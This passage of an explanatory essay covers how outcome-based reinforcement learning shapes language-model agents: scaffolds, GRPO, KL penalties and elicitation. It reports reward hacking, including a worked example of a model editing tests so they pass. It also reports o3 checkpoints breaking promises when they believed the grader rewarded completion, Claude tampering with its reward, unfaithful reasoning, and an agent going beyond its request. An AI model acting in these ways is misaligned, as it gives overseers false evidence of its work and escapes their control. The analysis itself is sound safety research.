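Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the stronger criticism that agents complete much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's data imply. He compares those forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. He attributes the gap to tests that favour clear-cut tasks, since a program has to be able to mark them. His argument is persuasive about how much ordinary work agents can take over, but it is less reassuring about safety, because some harmful tasks are clear-cut too. For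 example, it is usually easy to tell whether an attempt to break into a computer worked.

### The case for agency in plain English

Some researchers welcomed scaffolded agents as the safest kind of agent to build. They reasoned that if the network has no goals and the scaffold supplies one, the goal is a sentence in a file that anyone can read and change.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the fullest version of this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They compare "language agents" such as Auto-GPT and the residents of Smallville with agents that learn a task from a numerical reward.

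A numerical reward that captures what people want can be hard to write. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Researchers could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model can interpret ordinary English well enough to recognize that flipping the brick doesn't count.

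A trained agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Another team trained agents to open chests with keys in a setting with many chests and few keys. When the researchers then provided many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent told that keys are for opening chests has no reason to collect more than it needs.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that people, or another AI system, can oversee a language agent by inspecting its beliefs, goals and plans, which are sentences in its memory. The owner of the shop program could open the agent's notes and see whether it planned to remove the extra subtraction or to change the expected totals.

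They illustrate the size of the benefit with an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk down into six claims. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that AGI arrives, so they use only the last four and multiply the probabilities he gave them. Those four are that safe AGI will be much harder to build than unsafe AGI of similar ability (0.4), that some systems will meet inputs that make them seek power (0.65), that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control (0.4), and that losing control would be an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and halve the second:

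0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

Smaller reductions (half, a quarter and half) give 1.9%. The two results differ by a factor of nearly forty entirely because of the choice of reductions, so neither is a measurement. The reductions also include a prediction that developers would build language agents of this kind.

Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar conclusion by considering three possible sources of agency in a language-model agent. First, the model might be imitating an agent from its training text, which he thinks is mostly a side issue. Second, developers might have selected for agency by training the model to perform well at a task. He finds this "scary" because nobody would know what goals the selection had produced. Third, developers might have built agency in through the scaffold, which would let people read the system's deliberate thoughts and rewrite its goals. He calls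 this property "transparency-by-construction".

He advised developers to keep these sources apart. They could train a model to give honest and helpful answers to particular questions, but should avoid training it to be effective at large tasks in the world. He warned that a mixture could be worse than it looked, because a model that had acquired goals through selection might have a reason to misrepresent its thoughts in the text that people were relying on.

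### How readable the text really is

Readable text doesn't always mean what a person would take it to mean. *Scaffolded LLMs: Less Obvious Concerns*, a forum post that accepts much of the case for language agents, mentions "glitch tokens", strings that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely for no reason visible in the words. Ordinary ambiguity is a more common problem. Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, reported asking Auto-GPT to find people who were advertising tax avoidance schemes. It found them, then tried to pass the information on to the tax authority. The agent went beyond his request even though the request and the agent's steps were all in plain English.

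The post also argues that the features that make a scaffold easy for people to change also help the agent change it. An agent with access to its own files could rewrite its instructions, whereas a goal in a network's parameters would be hard for anyone to find, including the agent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a future model could develop a hidden goal and write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves that goal. They reply that the model doesn't know its answers are controlling an agent, and can't remember a scheme from one call to the next without writing it where people could see it. The first point is less convincing now, because current scaffolds give the model a list of tools and the results of its earlier actions, which is strong evidence that it is running inside an agent. The second point is stronger, though a model that would form the same plan whenever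 it saw the same situation wouldn't need to write the plan down.

### What developers did instead

The most serious objection came from critics who expected developers to train the core model itself by reinforcement learning, because this would produce better agents. The goal would then come partly from training and only partly from the sentence in the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated this pressure, conceding that language agents might do worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning at tasks that call for know-how or experiment. They suggested using reinforcement learning only in separate modules for narrow skills, leaving the core model at about GPT-4's level, and improving its memory and tools.

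Developers have replaced the core model many times since GPT-4, and they use reinforcement learning to train models, such as the one behind Codex CLI, on the same sort of task the models later perform in the loop. Newsroom America credits this kind of training with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. The agents that became useful therefore combine the two designs that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treated as rivals. The critics were right about the direction, and the 0.05% and 1.9% figures no longer describe deployed systems, even as illustrations.

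Part of the advantage has survived. Users still type their goals in ordinary language, and the scaffold can still record every command an agent runs. Models also still depend on written reasoning for long tasks. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested this on 43 sets of questions by making models answer without writing out any reasoning. Under this restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 reached 50% reliability only on questions that take a person about three minutes. That time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, much more slowly than METR's horizon. The two measures use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can't yet work out a day-long plan without writing out much of it.

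Three minutes of human thought is enough for a small deception, though, such as deciding to edit a test. The text might also fail to give the real reasons for an action. In an experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), GPT-3.5 and an early Claude argued for an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini couldn't reproduce the result with GPT-4 and so gave it little weight. But neither experiment tested a model trained heavily on outcomes, which is the case that matters now.

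That training can make a model's reasoning hard to read, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose reasoning was muddled and mixed languages. This fits a worry Cotton-Barratt had discussed, that systems optimised purely for performance would stop using language people can follow. His answer was that developers could insist on transparency and accept some loss of efficiency. DeepSeek did make the reasoning readable again with additional training for the full R1. Making it honest is harder, because a grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward whether or not the model actually used the reasoning it wrote.

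## What does training on outcomes change?

A scaffold doesn't change the network's parameters, but outcome-based reinforcement learning does. It makes the model's own attempts more likely when they score well, whereas pretraining makes text that somebody wrote more likely.

### Two objectives

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The model is again the policy, and a whole response is a trajectory.

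In both kinds of training, a program works out which small change to the parameters would most improve the objective. Mathematicians call this direction the gradient and write it ∇. With π for the model, one step of each kind looks like this:

pretraining, on a document x: ∇ log π(x)

outcome training, on an attempt y: R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so both steps adjust the model one token at a time. The second formula, the policy gradient, raises the probability of every token in an attempt in proportion to R, the reward the grader gave the attempt. A negative R lowers the probabilities.

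The two formulas differ in who wrote the text and in the factor R. The grader contributes only a number, so it can be anything that returns one, such as the shop program's twelve tests, a person who gives a rating, or a second model.

The no-stake argument relies on the premise that nothing a network outputs during pretraining can affect its score. That premise doesn't carry over to outcome training, where the score depends on what the network outputs. When developers train a model inside an agent loop, its output includes commands that change files, and the grader then examines those files. The no-stake argument therefore no longer gives a reason to think the network won't acquire goals about the world, though it doesn't follow that it will. The imitation argument also loses support, because the grader never compares an attempt with what a person would have written.

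### Scoring attempts against each other

A raw score is a poor guide to learning. If nearly every attempt at an easy task scores 1, pushing them all up teaches the model very little. The training program needs to know whether an attempt did better than usual, and older methods trained a second network to estimate what was usual. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model in 2024, uses the model's other attempts at the same task instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual version, which goes as follows:

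1. The model writes a group of attempts at one task.
2. A grader gives each attempt 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage in place of R, so tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and the others less likely.
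5. The program compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Once the ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction, say from 1 to 1.2, a further increase earns nothing. This is called clipping.
6. Some versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the shop program and two of them pass all twelve tests. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two passing attempts each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six failures each get −0.58. If one passing attempt removed the extra subtraction and the other edited the tests, every token in both still gets +1.73, including those in any wrong guess the model made and then abandoned. If all eight attempts had passed or all had failed, every advantage would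 be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. The standard deviation is small when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, which makes the advantages larger. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. Training therefore reinforces a success most strongly when the model usually fails the task, whether that success came from a clever repair or an edited test.

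### What the probabilities mean afterwards

Training on outcomes changes the network's parameters but not its structure, so the model still writes one token at a time. But the probabilities it assigns to tokens, which used to estimate how a text would continue, now also reflect which choices led to successful outcomes in training.

When a base model gives "bug" a probability of 70%, that is a forecast, which we could check by counting how often "bug" comes next in similar documents. After outcome training, 70% is only the rate at which the model will write "bug", and there is nothing to check it against. Suppose human text continues with "bug" 70% of the time and "test" 30% of the time, but attempts that continue with "bug" succeed 60% of the time and attempts that continue with "test" succeed 50% of the time. A good forecaster would stay at 70% and 30%, while a policy that maximises expected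 reward would write "bug" every time.

If training only maximises reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite earlier work in which training on reward made models' translations, summaries, stories and code less fluent and less varied.

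Developers can limit the collapse by penalising the model for moving away from the original. *CARE-RFT* (2026) finds that models trained with a common form of this penalty kept their factual accuracy and their calibration, meaning that their confidence still matched how often they were right. However, they improved less on a mathematics benchmark than models trained without it.

### Still a predictor, given success

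The best defence of the idea that a trained model remains a predictor starts from this penalty. With the penalty included, training maximises:

J(π) = expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over texts that π writes. β sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given divergence.

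Korbak and colleagues show that one policy does best on this objective:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each text keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward r, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The proof takes one step, which is to rewrite the objective as:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

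The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating a belief. The original model is the prior, the reward serves as the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief. On this reading, the trained model still predicts text, but on the assumption that the text will score well. Similarly, a reader who learns that a novel is a detective story expects different things on the next page, but still uses what she already knew about novels.

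This reading is nearly literal when a developer filters a model's outputs. To stop a model from cursing, for example, the developer could have a program discard every output that contains a curse and generate another. The remaining outputs keep their relative probabilities, so the model's behaviour is otherwise unchanged, without any training. Korbak and colleagues treat this kind of filtering and penalised training as two ways of approximating a distribution the developer has chosen. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of their argument, thought this was what one should want from a good predictor, since the feedback would be "just extracting a particular conditioned distribution".

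*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the result also holds for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, so adding tools doesn't invalidate the formula.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about this kind of training. They point out that training on reward without the penalty ruins a model, while some methods that keep the model close to a chosen distribution work well and are not reinforcement learning. They were writing in 2022, mainly about making models less offensive, where a developer wants varied and fluent text. A developer who wants a program to pass its tests has much less reason to care about variety.

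### When the prior stops mattering

How much comfort this reading offers depends on β. Imagine a harder version of the shop repair, and treat the choice of strategy as the model's single action. The original model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time, and honest attempts pass one time in five, for an expected reward of 0.2. It edits the tests the other 1% of the time, which always passes and earns 1. The formula then gives:

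| β | Weight of honest attempts | Weight of the exploit | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 × e^0.2 ≈ 1.21 | 0.01 × e^1 ≈ 0.027 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 × e^0.4 ≈ 1.48 | 0.01 × e^2 ≈ 0.074 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.99 × e^1 ≈ 2.69 | 0.01 × e^5 ≈ 1.48 | 35.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 × e^2 ≈ 7.32 | 0.01 × e^10 ≈ 220 | 96.8% |

Every row follows the same formula, so the model is "still a predictor, given success" in all of them. That description fits both a model that edits the tests one time in 45 and one that does so nearly every time, so the shop owner couldn't tell from it which one she has.

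The exploit becomes the more likely output when the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the original odds against it. With a difference of 0.8 and odds of 99 to 1, this happens when β falls below about 0.17. How people write is a good guide to what the model will do when β is well above that value, but when β is well below it, we need to know what the grader rewards.

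The word "conditioning" can also make the change sound smaller than it is. Out of 1,000 attempts by the original model, 10 would be exploits that pass and 198 would be honest attempts that pass, so if we kept only the passing attempts, 4.8% of them would be exploits. A β of 0.1 shifts the model much further toward exploits, about as far as keeping only strategies that had passed five times in a row.

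The example assumes that the model can choose its strategy but can't improve its honest attempts. In practice, training may also improve the honest repairs. If they passed 95% of the time, the exploit's share at a β of 0.1 would be only 1.6%. Training therefore increases the share of exploits most on tasks that a model can't yet do properly.

### How weak the penalty has become

Many recent recipes for training on checkable answers set β to zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, leaves out the penalty so that the model explores more. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it when training a tool-using model.

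*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains why developers once needed the penalty and may no longer need it. A grader that is itself a model trained on people's preferences is reliable only for text like the examples it learned from, so the penalty has to keep the model in training close to such text. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem works equally well on strange and ordinary text. But dropping the penalty also removes the tie to human writing that the continuity argument needs.

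Some recipes keep a small penalty. *SpatialThinker* (2025) trained a model to reason about the positions of objects in images and got its best results with a β of 0.01. Removing the penalty noticeably hurt performance. The right β depends on the scale of the rewards, so we can't apply that figure directly to the shop example. If we did, the exploit's share would be indistinguishable from 100%.

A penalty for drifting from a reference model can also be weaker than it looks if the reference is regularly replaced with the current model, as in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that when each round starts from the result of the last in this way, the effective penalty after m rounds is the original β divided by m. In the shop example, the first round at a β of 1 raises the exploit's probability from 1%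 to only 2.2%, but ten such rounds, each run to its optimum, raise it to 96.8%.

Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits how far the model moves in each update, not in total. But a model trained with zero penalty may still move only a limited distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Real training also usually ends well short of the formula's optimum. How far a model has actually moved is therefore more informative than the β in its training recipe.

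These training methods come from research papers, and the companies that make the most widely used agents may train theirs differently. Still, the continuity argument relies on a penalty that published methods often weaken or leave out.

### How reward hacking happens

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the task didn't intend. It can happen in the shop example because the grader measures only something close to what the owner wants, some strategy scores well without giving her that, and the model occasionally tries that strategy.

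At first, the average reward is 0.208. An exploit scores far above that and an honest attempt scores slightly below it on average, so training makes any exploit the model happens to try more likely. The model then tries it more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. The model doesn't need to understand that it is cheating or intend anything for this to happen.

Training on outcomes can reinforce an exploit only if the model happens to try it. If the model tries it in 1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8% chance of including it. At a rate of one in a million, the exploit might never occur during training. Pretraining therefore still matters, partly because it determines what the model is likely to try.

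A stronger penalty doesn't always prevent hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from another model acting as a judge. The trained model exploited its judge badly, according to a stronger judge not used in training. The researchers normally set the penalty to zero, but when they tried values from 0.001 to 0.1, they found similar hacking at every setting. A penalty discourages every departure from the original model, including honest improvements.

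A model's cheating doesn't prove that training on outcomes caused it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, distinguishes "task gaming", which is cheating on the task the model has been given, from exploiting a flawed reward during training. Its author suspects that training a model to be eager to satisfy people could increase task gaming, even if the training conversations offered nothing to cheat on. The post criticises a study for presenting models' cheating at chess as an example of exploiting a flawed reward during training without examining how the models were trained.

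### Does the model come to want reward?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that training a model on reward doesn't necessarily make reward the model's goal. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He didn't expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default.

Turner's argument begins with the policy gradient, in which a reward changes the agent so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. He suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the associations of the word "reward". Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. The robot was presumably processing information about rubbish when it earned the reward, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot may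 later learn that the button exists, but it hasn't been trained to care about it. If the robot cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could train it to stop tidying.

Turner argues that even if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, those agents may not want reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet it produced people who mostly want other things. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things.

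The main counter-argument is that training can produce an agent that learns to pursue reward itself. An answer to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* illustrates this with two levers, only one of which pays out. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after someone switches the payout to the right one. A network with a memory of its past rewards, trained by the same method but with repeated switches, learns to follow the reward. Even with its parameters fixed after training, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a switch and then changes over.

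Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient training methods, but such a method produced the second network. The second network's situation is also more like a coding agent's than the first's is, because an agent loop puts the results of earlier actions into the model's input. An agent that reads "two tests failed" and tries something else is responding to information very close to its training reward.

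By 2025, people were asking Turner whether reward hacking in language models had refuted him. He replied in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that these models find unintended solutions to tasks, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program, and that this differs from trying to increase the reward signal itself. He cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

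He also withdrew his earlier argument that training would strengthen other aims first because an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training. A language model reads about reward during pretraining, so it can have reward-related thoughts from the start, and training can strengthen them.

Several readers of the follow-up doubted that his distinction matters much for safety. One suggested that in some coding situations OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, "wants" to solve the task, meaning something closer to whatever earns reward than to what the user had in mind. Another pointed out that a deployed model usually has no reward signal to tamper with, so it is unclear how the two kinds of model would behave differently. They are right about the shop owner, whose tests are wrong either way, but the distinction matters more for predicting what a model will do when nobody is scoring it.

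Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

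| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the same method showed a similar upward trend on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied. The researchers put the information about the grader into training documents because a model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test and respond to being tested instead.

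The result counts against a simple reading of Turner's essay, in which training strengthens habits unrelated to the scoring. These models had some representation of a grader, and it influenced what they did. But the result doesn't show that they valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. The models also lacked the safety training a released product would normally get, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used.

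*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why training on outcomes leaves a model's motives uncertain. Training selects behaviour, and quite different motives can produce behaviour that scores equally well. A model could seek reward for its own sake. It could have an unrelated long-term aim and score well to keep its influence. Or it could have a mix of narrower drives, each of which works in a certain kind of task. The motives the developer intended often don't score as well as these, because a flawed grader sometimes gives higher scores to other behaviour.

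Three agents could all pass the shop's tests during training even if one aims for working code, one aims for passing tests and one aims to please whoever is checking. Suppose the owner then gives them a program that has no tests and won't be reviewed. The first agent still looks for the bug. The second has nothing to aim at unless it writes some tests, which might be easy ones. The third has no particular reason to do the job well. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out an important influence, which is what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives.

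Scores alone don't determine how a trained model behaves, partly because developers never train a model to the highest possible score. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current models never try some hacks that would have raised their scores, so they don't learn them and stay closer to the pretrained model. A defender of the predictor argument can fairly cite this, but it depends on how hard developers have trained their models so far, and it gets weaker as they train harder.

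### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

There are few public figures on how much AI training uses reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed a product head at Scale AI, which helps Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models. The product head said in February 2026 that reinforcement learning was involved in more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Much of this work is building practice environments, such as an imitation banking website where a model can try to complete tasks.

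That is one supplier's workload, which is weak evidence of how the laboratories divide their computing power. Pretraining mostly uses existing text, so a data company's demand could easily shift towards reinforcement learning long before computing budgets do. According to the early-2026 forum post on METR's time horizons, reinforcement learning had yet to reach a sizeable share of spending on computing. Højmark and colleagues write that leading laboratories are continuing to scale up reinforcement learning massively, but don't estimate its share.

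Developers have scaled up training on outcomes, though its share relative to imitation is unclear. Byrnes warned that this change could overturn his 99% estimate for imitation.

But even if we knew exactly what share of computing power went to this training, we couldn't tell from it how much the training had changed a model's behaviour. The model in the shop example could already edit a test. A grader that rewarded such edits raised their rate from 1% to 96.8% without the model learning any new skill.

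## Does reinforcement learning create new agency or bring out what was already there?

If training on outcomes only makes a model do more often what it could already do after learning from human writing, the predictor argument is still somewhat reassuring. A coding agent would still be imitating people, and it might share the limits and restraint of those who wrote the text.

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean making a model reliably show an ability it already had, rather than teaching it a new one. They have studied it mostly in mathematics, code and games, where a program can check the answer, and much less in agency itself. The results still bear on agency because these tasks require planning several steps ahead, noticing mistakes and trying other approaches. In February 2026, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* called the debate "fundamental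 and unresolved", though experiments since then have narrowed it.

### Giving the model many attempts

Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on the first try. But over 64 attempts, it has about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once, because the chance that it fails every time is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%.

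If reinforcement learning teaches a new ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. If it only brings out an ability the base model already had, the trained model should do better on the first attempt, but the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

The base model can even overtake. Suppose training makes a model very reliable on one problem, but the model loses an approach that occasionally worked on another:

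| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

### Evidence that the ability was already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared openly available models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had received outcome-based reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, in some cases by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the untrained versions overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Results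 were similar for programming and for problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

They also found that as one model trained, its success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while its success rate with 256 attempts gradually fell.

A base model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, they found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. On two harder competition problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. The trained model's answers resembled those the base model was most likely to write. Two problems is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the other findings.

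*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) takes the argument further by changing only how a program draws text from a base model, with no additional training. The method favours whole answers that are likely under the model by raising each answer's probability to a power. If the power is 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Calculating this exactly for every possible answer is infeasible, so the program approximates it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and using the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the changes. The base model's single answers were then about as good as those of a model trained by a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better. No grader was involved, so the information about which reasoning was good must have come from the base model.

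Venhoff and Arcuschin (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce a trained model's behaviour using its base model. The base model wrote the text, and on only about 5–12% of tokens they adjusted its internal state to push it towards a particular kind of reasoning step. This recovered roughly 76% of the improvement that reinforcement learning had produced.

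Their title is also a fair summary of what this leaves for training to do. A base model may know how to check a calculation but not tend to do so at the right moment. Timing is a significant addition for an agent, because deciding when to check, give up or try again is much of what we would call pursuing a goal.

The same method recovered far less of the improvement in models trained by distillation, where a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Both results suggest that these methods can detect new learning when it happens.

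### How much information training has to add

Another way to tell elicitation from teaching is to measure how much a model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this:

excess description length = Σ (loss on each new example − final loss on test examples)

The loss on each example is measured just before the model trains on it, and the sum runs over the training examples. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, and the model starts by guessing, for a loss of 1 bit per answer. If its loss falls to 0.1 bits after three examples, it has learned about 3 × (1 − 0.1), or 2.7 bits. If its loss falls steadily to the same level over 10,000 examples, the figure is about 4,500 bits. The final performance is the same, but in the first case the model needed very little information about what to do.

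*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models and finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level of performance. Sometimes a single example is enough to elicit it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. Donoway and colleagues analyse training on correct answers, not reinforcement learning, so their measure can't be used to determine whether an agent's training mostly elicited capabilities or taught new ones.

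If outcome training only elicits abilities the base model already has, that is an odd thing to find comforting. It would mean that any dangerous abilities the training produces were already there, and that someone could have brought them out with a small amount of training. Ordinary tests might not have revealed them, because a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical in such tests, as Donoway and colleagues point out.

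### Evidence that training can build new strategies

Reinforcement learning can create abilities in other kinds of system. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero dropped this stage and became stronger by playing against itself. But a board game offers a limited number of moves, while an untrained language model would produce random tokens and practically never earn a reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that developers therefore have to start from a pretrained network.

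*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, makes the best-known claim that reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond its starting abilities. It argues that a model trained this way for long enough can solve some problems that its base model fails even after many attempts. But when benchmarks are public and training data is web-scale, it is hard to know what the base model had already seen.

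*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a network only on a small, invented world of symbols. Its rules say which strings can be replaced by a single symbol. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". Pretraining showed the network only one replacement at a time. In the later task, the network had to reduce a long string to a particular symbol using at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, making one replacement at a time took too many tokens, so the network needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

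The grader gave 1 for reaching the right symbol in the right format and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each, or about 33,000 attempts in total, so its average chance of success was probably below one in 10,000. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, even though they were harder than any it had trained on.

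A program could check every step because the rules are known. Early in training, the successful solutions mostly used single replacements. Later, valid shortcuts became more common, and the network increasingly reused those it had already found.

The comparison method in this experiment is relevant to the idea that a trained model is still a predictor, but one that predicts what a successful attempt would contain. Abdulsalam and colleagues took another copy of the network, kept only its successful attempts and trained it to predict them, using the same tasks and grader. This copy improved faster at first, then levelled off. It learned to copy everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps, whereas reinforcement learning also used failed attempts, making the steps common in them less likely. Training on outcomes therefore had an effect here that imitating successes didn't.

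A repeat of the main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles about simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned to remove one component at a time. At that stage, it rarely solved the harder puzzles, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. On 7 of 9 puzzles, it also correctly applied a shortcut that it had never been shown and that training had never required.

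This is the best evidence so far that outcome training can build a strategy that the starting model practically never produces. It doesn't show that training can build one from nothing, because the symbol network never reliably developed shortcuts when pretraining seldom showed several replacements in a row. Making the replacements more frequent didn't help unless they also occurred in sequences.

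### Why both sides find what they expect

Shen and colleagues saw both effects in the same models. They pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, had them imitate written-out lines of play, then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that a network already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Success with one attempt rose substantially, while success with 16 attempts stayed nearly flat in the larger networks. These averages alone would not have revealed the correct moves that emerged on hard puzzles.

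In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes solves the whole problem, training makes it do so more often. If it can do every part but never puts them together, training has to teach it to combine them. If it can't do one of the parts, it has to learn that part first. Qu tested this scheme on artificial tasks with three small models, so it is more useful as a way of organising the results than as a proven law.

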